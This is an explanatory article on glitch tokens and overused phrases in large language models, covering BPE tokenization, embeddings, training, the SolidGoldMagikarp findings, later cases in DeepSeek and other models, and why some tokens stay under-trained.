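# Glitch tokens and anomalous recurring phrases in large language models

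## How tokenizers and training work

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a run of punctuation or a longer string that the model handles as a single unit. A few tokens, which researchers call glitch tokens, make a model behave wrongly when they appear in the input, typically because the model cannot repeat them. Models also have recurring phrases, which are phrases, names or words that they produce far more often than human writers do in the same setting.

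In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" and returned "distribute" instead, as Rumbelow and Watkins found in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). Later models fail on other strings. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison (2025) described a test that tells a model to repeat a string and output nothing else. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek variously mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Recurring phrases are a different kind of anomaly. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors that no user had requested, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

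The problem with " SolidGoldMagikarp" is that the model cannot interpret the string when it appears in the input. ChatGPT interprets the word "goblin" correctly but uses it too often. These problems can have different causes, because one process creates a model's list of tokens and another trains the model to use them.

### From text to tokens

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with a whole number, its ID. Developers most commonly build the vocabulary with variants of byte-pair encoding (BPE), as Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov note in *From Where Words Come* (2026). BPE began as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, because translation systems were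 typically limited to vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and struggled with rare names and compounds.

BPE starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and counts again. Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a toy corpus of five words: "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The first three merges are as follows.

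| Merge | Counts of neighbouring pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u+g 20, p+u 17, u+n 16, h+u 15, g+s 5, b+u 4 | ug |
| 2 | u+n 16, h+ug 15, p+u 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+u 4 | un |
| 3 | h+ug 15, p+un 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+un 4 | hug |

The vocabulary now has ten entries: the seven letters plus "ug", "un" and "hug". Its size is always the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, so a developer picks a size and the algorithm runs until it reaches it. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. It splits "bug" into "b" and "ug", and "unhug" into "un" and "hug", although neither word is in the corpus.

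If someone adds a page on which the username "xqz" appears 30 times, the pairs x+q and q+z each have a count of 30, more than any pair in the table. The first two merges therefore turn "xqz" into a single token before "ug" is merged. In general, while a word that occurs *n* times is still split into pieces, the pairs inside it have counts of at least *n*, so BPE will not merge any pair with a lower count. Every word more frequent than the last pair merged therefore ends up as one token.

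Tokenizer training counts every occurrence equally, so thirty mentions on one page have the same effect as thirty mentions by thirty authors. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, to a single document that illustrates how long a Java variable name can be by repeating misspelt placeholder Latin without spaces.

Merging also leaves some tokens unused. If the toy example runs for three more merges, "pun", "pug" and "hugs" become tokens too. The token "ug" stays in the vocabulary, even though it no longer occurs as a separate token anywhere in the corpus.

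Unlike the toy tokenizer, many real ones start from the 256 possible bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead of letters, so they can represent any character in any script. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens: the 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merges and one end-of-text marker.

Most tokenizers also split the text into words before they count pairs, and merges can't cross word boundaries. "New York" therefore cannot become one token, however common it is, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues point out in *TokSuite* (2025). A username or variable name has no spaces, so it can become a single, very long token. GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the word, so " hug" and "hug" are different tokens, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" starts with a space.

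### Embeddings, output vectors and softmax

A token's ID is only a row number in a large table. The model uses it to look up the token's embedding, which is the list of numbers in that row. Training sets these numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar embeddings.

A person can copy an unfamiliar word letter by letter, but a model that receives "hug" as token number 9 gets only a row of numbers, without the letters. It can learn about the spelling only from other text. If training never put anything useful in the row, the model has no other information about the token.

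The model's layers then combine the embeddings of all the tokens so far into a new vector, *h*, which carries its prediction of what comes next. A second table holds an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token *i* is the dot product of *h* with that token's output vector *u*ᵢ (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results):

zᵢ = h · uᵢ

Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

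pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and −4, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 0.02, and their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.08%. In practice, the model never produces a token that scores well below the others. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

The program divides all the scores by a setting called temperature before applying the softmax. A low temperature makes the top token more likely. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top token, so a word that scores only slightly higher than the others can appear every time.

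The two tables are large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers, so each table holds about 579 million numbers and the two together hold 1.16 billion. Some models save space by using one table for both jobs, which is called tied embeddings. Land and Bartolo found tied embeddings in GPT-2 and in Google's Gemma models, but most of the models they examined keep two tables.

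To repeat a token, a model has to recognise its embedding in the input and then give its output vector the highest score. Either step can fail. Even if *h* points exactly along the right token's output vector, another token with a longer vector in a similar direction can score higher, and the model will then consistently produce the wrong word. The name "failure of reading" fits because the trigger is a string in the input, but it is slightly loose because part of the fault may lie in the output table.

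### Pretraining and post-training

Training begins with random numbers in both tables and in all the layers between them. In pretraining, the model works through a huge body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token, and the training program adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce that penalty. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources, and a shorter stage followed with 100 billion tokens of selected material. The penalty doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so if an error is regular enough to be predictable, predicting it lowers the penalty and the model learns it along with everything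 else.

Each prediction during training adjusts every output vector, but only the embeddings of tokens that appear in the input. The output vector for the correct token moves towards *h*, and the others move away from *h*, each in proportion to the probability the model gave its token. In a model with separate tables, the embedding of a token that never appears therefore stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, which reduces the size of the model's weights slightly at each step.

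A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model on them with the same penalty as before. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for this stage, used 2.1 million such examples. Models wrote some of these answers. Ettinger and colleagues had other models generate the worked reasoning in their examples, so one model's turns of phrase can pass into the next.

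The next stage trains the model on preference data. Each item is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The Olmo 3 recipe does this with direct preference optimization, on about 150,000 pairs in the version that *Alignment Pretraining* used. The model learns from any difference between the two answers, so if the better ones happen to contain a certain expression more often, the model becomes more likely to use it.

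In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scorer can check a mathematical result, but it has to judge tone or general helpfulness, and that judgement may favour features nobody meant to encourage. A single score typically covers the whole answer, so a word that doesn't affect the answer's quality can become more frequent because it often appears in high-scoring answers.

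Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 45 billion tokens for post-training and 5.93 trillion for pretraining, a ratio of less than 1%. Post-training still has a large effect on style. OpenAI attributes the similar personalities of its gpt-oss models and ChatGPT to similar reinforcement learning. When a model overuses a word, the source may therefore be the pretraining text, the example answers, the preference pairs or the reward, and separate evidence is needed to identify which.

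### The vocabulary comes first

All of this training happens after the vocabulary is final. The embedding table needs one row per token, so developers must choose the vocabulary before they can create the table, and they normally keep the same vocabulary from then on. OpenAI used one tokenizer across all training stages of gpt-oss.

A tokenizer's vocabulary is usually built from much less text than the model is trained on. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) built vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens from 10 GB of text. Chizhov and colleagues built theirs from a random 0.25% of the code they had collected, about 36,000 files out of 14.4 million. In a sample of that size, one repetitive file can make a string frequent enough to enter the vocabulary.

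The text used to build a tokenizer is often a different collection from the text used to train the model. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the typing error "teh". A tokenizer built on web text full of this error may well make "teh" a token, while one built on carefully edited text will not. A problem arises when a developer uses the first tokenizer but trains the model on the second kind of text, because "teh" is then in the vocabulary but hardly ever in the training data. Such combinations are common because many developers reuse an existing tokenizer. Meta used GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models, and the research group EleutherAI used the tokenizer from its GPT-NeoX-20B model for its Pythia models.

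Olmo 3's tokenizer and embeddings are based on text from different organisations. The tokenizer derives from cl100k, which OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the embeddings were learned from text that the Allen Institute chose. A string that was common in OpenAI's text and missing from the Institute's can still have a row in the embedding table, but the model has no examples from which to learn that row's values. Land and Bartolo use the term "under-trained" for tokens that appear rarely or never in the training text.

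## Glitch tokens and how they were discovered

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, developing a way to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen output. Their method adjusts a prompt's embeddings step by step until the chosen output becomes likely. It depends on tokens with related meanings having embeddings that are close together. Rumbelow and Watkins examined this closeness with k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups, each around an average point, or centroid.

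To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token whose embedding was nearest to the group's centroid. Over many runs, the same few strings came up instead of typical members of the group, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings rarely belonged to the group whose centroid they were nearest to.

Many of these tokens were among the nearest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary's embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first suspected, incorrectly, that they had the shortest embeddings, which would put them near zero. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) gives the distances for GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. The average token was 1.003 from the centroid, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from it.

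Geometry explains why such a token keeps turning up. Suppose that every ordinary token lies at distance 1 from the overall centroid, and that a group's centroid lies at distance *r* from it. The average squared distance between the group's members and their centroid is then 1 − *r*². If *r* is 0.5, a typical member is about 0.87 from the group's centroid, while a token at the overall centroid is only 0.5 away. The central token is closer than a typical member whenever *r* is below about 0.71, and in a space of thousands of dimensions, few members are much closer than the typical one.

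Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens because their embeddings were close to the centroid. They suspected that training had barely changed these embeddings from their starting values, but had no good argument for why this would put them there. The tokens are not central in every model. The smallest GPT-2 model showed the same pattern as GPT-J, but in GPT2-xl, the largest, the odd tokens were about 3.3 from the centroid, against an average of 1.8, and were among the farthest of all. The tokens nearest the centroid of GPT2-xl were everyday ones such as " It" and " That".

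### What GPT-3 returned

A web search turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Because ChatGPT didn't let them set the temperature, they switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0 and asked the model to repeat each string, using twelve slightly different wordings. These are some of the results.

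| String in the request | Response from davinci-instruct-beta |
|---|---|
| " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| "MpServer" | "We are not amused." |
| "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| " guiActiveUn" | "You are not a robot." or "You are a banana." |

"SpaceEngineers" is itself a glitch token, so the model could produce one of these strings in place of another. Many other responses were evasions, such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of several thousand responses contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that the models repeat without difficulty. They could not explain why it appeared so often.

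At temperature 0 the same prompt should always give the same answer, but with these strings it often did not. The two answers to " guiActiveUn" came up about equally often, and "StreamerBot" produced the insult on some runs and an evasion on others. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long calculation can differ very slightly from one run to the next. This normally changes nothing, because the top token has a clear lead. When two tokens have almost the same score, however, a tiny difference decides which one the model picks, and all the text that follows depends on that choice. Such near-ties should be more common when a model has no useful information about a string.

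Rumbelow and Watkins then searched the whole vocabulary. They asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and discarded those it repeated correctly, ignoring differences in capitalization and hyphens. A few thousand remained, and they gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. They labelled 133 of them "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group is mostly word endings that seldom stand alone. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics" and "ignty" as "sovereignty".

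These tests alone don't show whether a model fails to recognise a string or fails to produce it. A reader of the second post asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, to list words associated with each string. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" the list began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide, Spread". The model treated the token as something like "distribute" even though the task didn't require producing it, so at least for this token, the failure is in recognising the string.

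Strange answers should be interpreted cautiously because the wording of a request can produce their theme, as happened in the same thread. The reader told the model that a list of glitch tokens was a coded language and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor described itself. The answer began "I am a powerful being". Given the same request without any tokens, the model answered "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential".

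### Where the strings came from

Several of the strings are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Adinida and Smartstocks were all prolific counters. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) reports that the user davidjl123 made 163,477 posts there. A name repeated that often can become a token, even though a model can learn almost nothing about language from it.

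Another group of tokens, including the character names " Leilan" and " Skydragon", comes from the Japanese mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*. A run of Japanese tokens that spells "thirty-one" comes from a dungeon in the game that advertised an ice-cream chain. Watkins (2023), in *The ' petertodd' phenomenon*, reports that the commentator nostalgebraist looked through the publicly accessible one-fifth of the text used to build OpenAI's tokenizer and found garbled text dumps from the game.

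Some tokens, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity", are field names from the code behind online shops' product pages. Others came from the log and save files of computer games. "ForgeModLoader" is from *Minecraft*, and about ten tokens, including " guiActiveUnfocused", are from the space-flight game *Kerbal Space Program*. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from text that included such material and then trained the models on more carefully selected text.

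Many of the tokens are also parts of longer ones. The vocabulary contains "reportprint", "embedreportprint", "cloneembedreportprint" and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". The shorter ones are left over from earlier merges and, like "ug" in the toy corpus, rarely appear on their own.

The origins of a few tokens were still unclear in 2023, including that of "?????-?????-", which had prompted the crudest insult. Lao Mein (2024), in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, searched a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text for every token on the list and reported a source for almost all of them. These sources explain how the strings entered the vocabulary, but not why GPT-3 replaced one username with "distribute" and another with a number.

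### The cases of " petertodd" and " davidjl"

The token " petertodd" matches the online handle of a Bitcoin developer, though Watkins stresses that his work is about the token, not any person. He became interested in it after he made one of his requests less polite by adding "immediately": "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me immediately!" About half the time, davinci-instruct-beta spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" in capitals, with a hyphen after every letter. Otherwise it produced an N followed by an endless string of n's. The same wording produced nothing remarkable with any other glitch token.

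When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta about the string " petertodd" in casual terms, many answers read as if he had asked about "tyrant", "antagonist" or "entitlement". The more heavily post-trained text-davinci-003 wrote about other subjects instead. Watkins had it write 2,000 poems about " petertodd" at temperature 0.7. Only 12 of them mentioned " petertodd", while 1,042 mentioned " Leilan" and 485 mentioned " Skydragon".

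Some of davinci-instruct-beta's poems had cryptocurrency themes, which suggests that the model had learned something about the token in training. In the word-association test, the list for " gmaxwell", the handle of another Bitcoin developer, began "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin". A model can therefore learn some correct information about a token and still fail when it appears in a prompt.

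ChatGPT stopped failing on these strings around 14 February 2023, days after the first posts appeared. Rumbelow and Watkins thought OpenAI had fixed the problem. Watkins (2024), in *' petertodd's last stand*, came to think that OpenAI had instead switched ChatGPT to a newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The old vocabulary encoded " petertodd" as a single token that the model had not learned, whereas the new one probably splits it into " pet", "erto" and "dd", which also appear in other words in the model's training data.

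The username " davidjl" remained a glitch token under the new tokenizer. In June 2023 users found that GPT-4 mistook it for "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", as Willison reported. He gives its ID as 23282, which is its number in the GPT-2 vocabulary, but the newer vocabulary also has a token for the string.

The older models changed as well. Earlier in 2023, davinci-instruct-beta had answered "?????-?????-" with the insult every time. When Watkins reran his requests late that year, it gave the insult in only about 3% of runs and repeated the string correctly in the rest. He could not find out what had changed, and OpenAI withdrew all its GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun these tests.

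### Identifying the model behind an assistant

If training has hardly changed a token's embedding from its random starting values, the word it resembles is a matter of chance. An assistant post-trained from a base model should inherit that resemblance, because the post-training data is unlikely to contain the token either. Janus and jdp (2023) used this idea in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* to match OpenAI's assistants with their base models.

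They asked each assistant to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted which token it strongly favoured at the start of its answer. They then gave the same prompt to five base models and compared the probability each assigned to that token. For each assistant, the table shows the two base models that assigned it the highest probability.

| Assistant | Token | Probability in assistant | Highest base model | Second-highest base model |
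|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Re | 24.4% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | An | 65.2% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | Go | 11.9% | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-001 | inc | 67.2% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | dis | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.06% |

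The last two rows test a case where the answer was already known, because code-davinci-002 is the base of both assistants. Code-davinci-002 leads the next model by a factor of more than 500. The base model was split almost evenly between "disperse" and "distribute", and each assistant had settled on one of them. The match between text-curie-001 and curie is nearly as clear.

The matches for the two smallest models are much weaker. Babbage leads by a factor of 2.5 in the row for text-babbage-001, but it leads by the same factor in the row for text-davinci-001, where janus and jdp rightly saw no match. That lead would not be enough to pair text-babbage-001 with babbage if their names were not similar, and the lead in the ada row is even smaller. The method also found no base model for davinci-instruct-beta. It can confirm that two models are related when the signal is strong, but a failed match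 is little evidence that they are unrelated.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Glitch tokens have also been found outside OpenAI's older models. In January 2025 one experimenter, whose catalogue Willison described, searched for them in the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3. Many of its 128,000 tokens are Chinese, and these often contain partial characters because the tokenizer works on bytes. The experimenter removed most strings with non-standard characters, so the catalogue covers almost none of the Chinese part of the vocabulary. The experimenter then asked the model twice to repeat each of the remaining 70,698 strings.

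Many failures involved pieces of longer strings, like the "merely confused" tokens of GPT-3. DeepSeek-V3 turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY" and "reeNode" into "TreeNode". The model's interpretation of other tokens varied. When asked who "John Nameeee" was, it answered about John McCain on one occasion and John the Baptist on another, so it was substituting whatever suited the context.

Perhaps a hundred of the failing tokens came from Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. One was "kasarangang", the Cebuano word for "moderate", which the model sometimes rendered as "°C" or "temperature". The experimenter attributes this to the word's frequent use in descriptions of climate on Cebuano Wikipedia. The model had apparently learned the contexts in which the word appears, but not the word itself.

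R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a special token marks where the reasoning ends. R1 sometimes treated " Nameeee" as that token, and its reasoning then broke off in the wrong place. When the experimenter sent them alone, most of the other English glitch tokens either had a similar effect or led R1 to answer a very specific arithmetic question that was not in the prompt. Glitch tokens could therefore disrupt the separation between R1's reasoning and its answer, whereas in GPT-3 they only spoiled the answer.

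### A taxonomy of 7,895 tokens

Individuals did most of these searches, sorting odd answers by hand. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) set up a uniform test for seven models: three from OpenAI, two Llama 2 models from Meta, and the open models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. The models use three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total.

Each model had to repeat every token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length. A token's glitch score is the number of tasks the model gets right, with a minus sign in front, so a token scores −3 if the model gets all three right. Li and colleagues call any token with a score of −2 or higher a glitch token, which means that one failure is enough. They ran the models at temperature 0, repeated each experiment five times, and found 7,895 glitch tokens.

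Three of the researchers then sorted the tokens by appearance, first separately and then together. They arrived at five types, and the share of each type varies widely between models.

| Type | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word token: common words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 8.0% | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Letter token: letters that form no word | davidjl | 26.1% | 6.3% | 27.4% |
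| Character token: no letters at all | ?????-?????- | 36.4% | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Letter-character token: letters mixed with symbols | \GeneratedValue | 16.9% | 34.8% | 1.9% |
| Special token: contains non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters | réalis | 12.6% | 8.4% | 45.6% |

They also sorted the wrong answers into five symptoms: spelling mistakes, statements that the model cannot do the task, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question, and random characters. Random characters were the most common symptom in the repetition task for all seven models, accounting for 53% of the failures in text-davinci-003 and 72% in GPT-4. Unrelated answers, which made " SolidGoldMagikarp" famous, accounted for only 9.7% and 0.8%. The most striking failures, which the early posts had concentrated on, were not typical.

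The tokenizer alone does not determine which tokens fail. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 share a vocabulary, and their sets of glitch tokens overlapped by 65%. The two Llama 2 models also share a vocabulary, but their sets overlapped by only 34%.

The taxonomy classifies tokens by their appearance, but strings of the same type can fail for different reasons. Some failures occur even though the model reads the token correctly. In one example, GPT-4 refused to repeat a slur, which shows that it had recognised the word.

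### Definition by cause and definition by symptom

Li and colleagues define a glitch token by its symptom. *Glitch Tokens* (Raemon and CronoDAS, 2023), a short wiki entry, does the same and covers any token causing "anomalous output". A later review under Rumbelow and Watkins's first post instead defines the tokens by their cause: the tokenizer created some tokens that were very rare or absent in the training data, so the model mapped them to more or less random features. Land and Bartolo call such tokens "under-trained".

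The two definitions agree on " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-3 but differ on rare tokens that cause no trouble. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 85 of their tokens on three models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy, instead of making a request.

| Model | Glitch tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
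|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT2-xl copied about half of the tokens, although they are just as odd there as in the other GPT-2 model. Tokens that are rare in the training text are more likely to fail, but an under-trained token can still pass. The nonsense strings were also unfamiliar, but they caused far less trouble than unfamiliar tokens because the tokenizer splits them into small pieces that the models were well trained on.

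Common words can also be classed as glitch tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", which makes it a glitch token under Li and colleagues' rule. A model can represent a word's meaning correctly and still misspell it, because it processes each token as a unit, without direct access to the letters inside. When Li and colleagues looked for their 7,895 tokens in three widely used collections of instructions and conversations, the tokens made up more than 2% of the text on average. Tokens that are common in such material are unlikely to be missing from the training text, so many of the 7,895 must fail for some other reason.

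Both definitions are useful if they keep separate names. "Under-trained" describes a token's history, which someone with the training text can check by counting how often the token occurs. "Glitch token" describes how a particular model behaves on a particular task, and the number of glitch tokens depends heavily on how strict the task is. Word fragments such as "ysics" show why one label can't replace the other. This token seldom occurs by itself, but the model plainly associates it with physics, and the model's only error is to complete the word.

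The seahorse emoji falls outside both definitions. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every emoji, has never included a seahorse. In 2025 users noticed that several leading models generated claims that one existed. Asked to show it, the models produced a fish, a horse or some other animal, sometimes followed by a series of corrections and more wrong emoji. The models process the word "seahorse" correctly, and the error does not come from an under-trained token, because the requested character does not exist. The error is a factual one, and many people also believe that the emoji exists. It resembles a glitch token only in the final step, where the model has to select a token and the nearest available one is wrong.

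In late July 2026, users reported a stranger failure in Claude Opus 5, then Anthropic's newest model. It sometimes answered certain incomplete messages with text that looked like a user's side of a conversation. Nicholls, a psychologist who studies delusions associated with AI, collected several hundred such responses in *What Claude Saw Below* (2026). They included requests in the voice of a user, fragments of fiction, and a journal's rejection letter for a study he had never carried out. Many drew on details that Claude had saved from his earlier conversations.

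Some users suspected that the model was leaking other people's messages, but Nicholls considers this very unlikely. The responses he received contained details of his own life, and the supposed users wrote with expressions Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely". He suggests that the model treated the incomplete message as a text to continue, as a base model would, and that its post-training had included enough user messages for it to imitate them. This is one user's account, and Anthropic had not commented publicly when he wrote it.

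No single token explains these responses. Several different message endings triggered them, and the same message could produce an ordinary reply on one attempt and an invented user on the next. When R1 misidentified where its reasoning ended, the experimenter could identify " Nameeee" as the trigger and get a normal answer by leaving it out. With Opus 5, the trigger seems to have been the shape of the whole message, which a token-by-token search of the vocabulary would not have found.

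## Why some tokens are never properly trained

A glitch token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" starts as a string that appears often in the text developers use to build the tokenizer. Before training the model, the developers filter their text, remove duplicate passages or switch to another collection. The string becomes rare or disappears from the training text, but its token stays in the vocabulary.

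Removing duplicates can by itself leave a token undertrained. If an odd string sits in a footer that appears on 10,000 pages, BPE counts it 10,000 times. If a program then deletes repeated passages, the string may appear only once in the model's training data.

One token in GPT-2's vocabulary is a run of 64 alternating "Ã" and "Â" characters, garbling that appears when software misreads a page's encoding. Lao Mein's *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counts 9,468 occurrences of the token in OpenWebText, the public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. It traces the token to archive.org, where a few old comments contain hundreds of thousands of these characters. A filter that dropped those comments would leave the token without training examples.

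*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens in general to this mismatch between the two bodies of text. One way to test this explanation is to compare models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of tokens in each vocabulary whose vectors looked least trained. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even on prompts designed to elicit it.

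| Model | Tokenizer | Same text for tokenizer and model? | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | Yes | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | Yes | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | No | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Similar | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | No | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | No | 200 of 999 |

EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX tokenizer from a text collection called the Pile and trained both GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same collection. The Allen Institute used that tokenizer for OLMo but trained the model on other text, and OLMo has more than ten times as many confirmed tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in size and design, so this is not a controlled experiment, but both tokenizers show the pattern expected from a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and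 the model's training text.

### What training does to an absent token

Training adjusts each number in the model according to its gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes when that number changes. For the output vectors, the gradient follows from the softmax formula. The derivative of the penalty L = −ln *p* with respect to the score of token *i* is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if token *i* is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. Since zᵢ = h · uᵢ, the gradient for the token's output vector is

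∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)h

Training subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a small number η, the learning rate. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 88%, 12% and 0.08%. If the first token is the right one, the factors pᵢ − yᵢ are about −0.12, 0.12 and 0.0008, so the first output vector moves towards *h* and the other two move away from it.

For a token that never occurs in the training text, yᵢ is always 0, so each prediction moves its output vector away from *h* by ηpᵢh. The output vectors of all absent tokens move away from the same series of vectors, so they drift in roughly the same direction. The differences between them also shrink, because if one absent token has a higher score than another for some *h*, it also has a higher probability, and training pushes its vector back further.

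The shared direction follows from the formula. How tightly the vectors bunch together depends on their starting values and the length of training. Land and Bartolo call their account of these representations a working hypothesis. They suggest that *h* comes to contain a constant component that gives every never-correct token a very low score at once. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) credits a similar idea to Biś and colleagues, who in 2021 attributed a drift shared by all the vectors to the constant updating of rare and unused tokens.

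In a model with separate tables, only weight decay changes the embedding of an absent token. At each step, decay multiplies the embedding by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. After *T* steps its length is

starting length × (1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ starting length × exp(−ηλT)

With a learning rate η of 0.0003, a weight decay λ of 0.1 and T = 100,000 steps, ηλT is 3, so the embedding shrinks to e⁻³, or about 5%, of its starting length. It still points in its random starting direction. After a million steps, it would shrink to about 10⁻¹³ of its starting length.

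*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula on four small models with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 500 of which never occurred in the text. With weight decay and separate tables for embeddings and output vectors, all 500 embeddings shrank by the predicted factor, to five significant digits, while their output vectors kept a normal length. The embeddings also kept a normal length when the model used one table for both, or when decay did not apply to embeddings.

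The same pattern appears in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that trained for about 1.22 million steps. Its embedding table has 251 rows with lengths near zero, and 250 of those lengths are between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², close to what the formula gives for a token that never appeared. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. The sample is less than 0.01% of what the model processed, so it can't rule out a few occurrences. The near-identical lengths are stronger evidence, because an update from a real occurrence would have made a row's length differ from the others.

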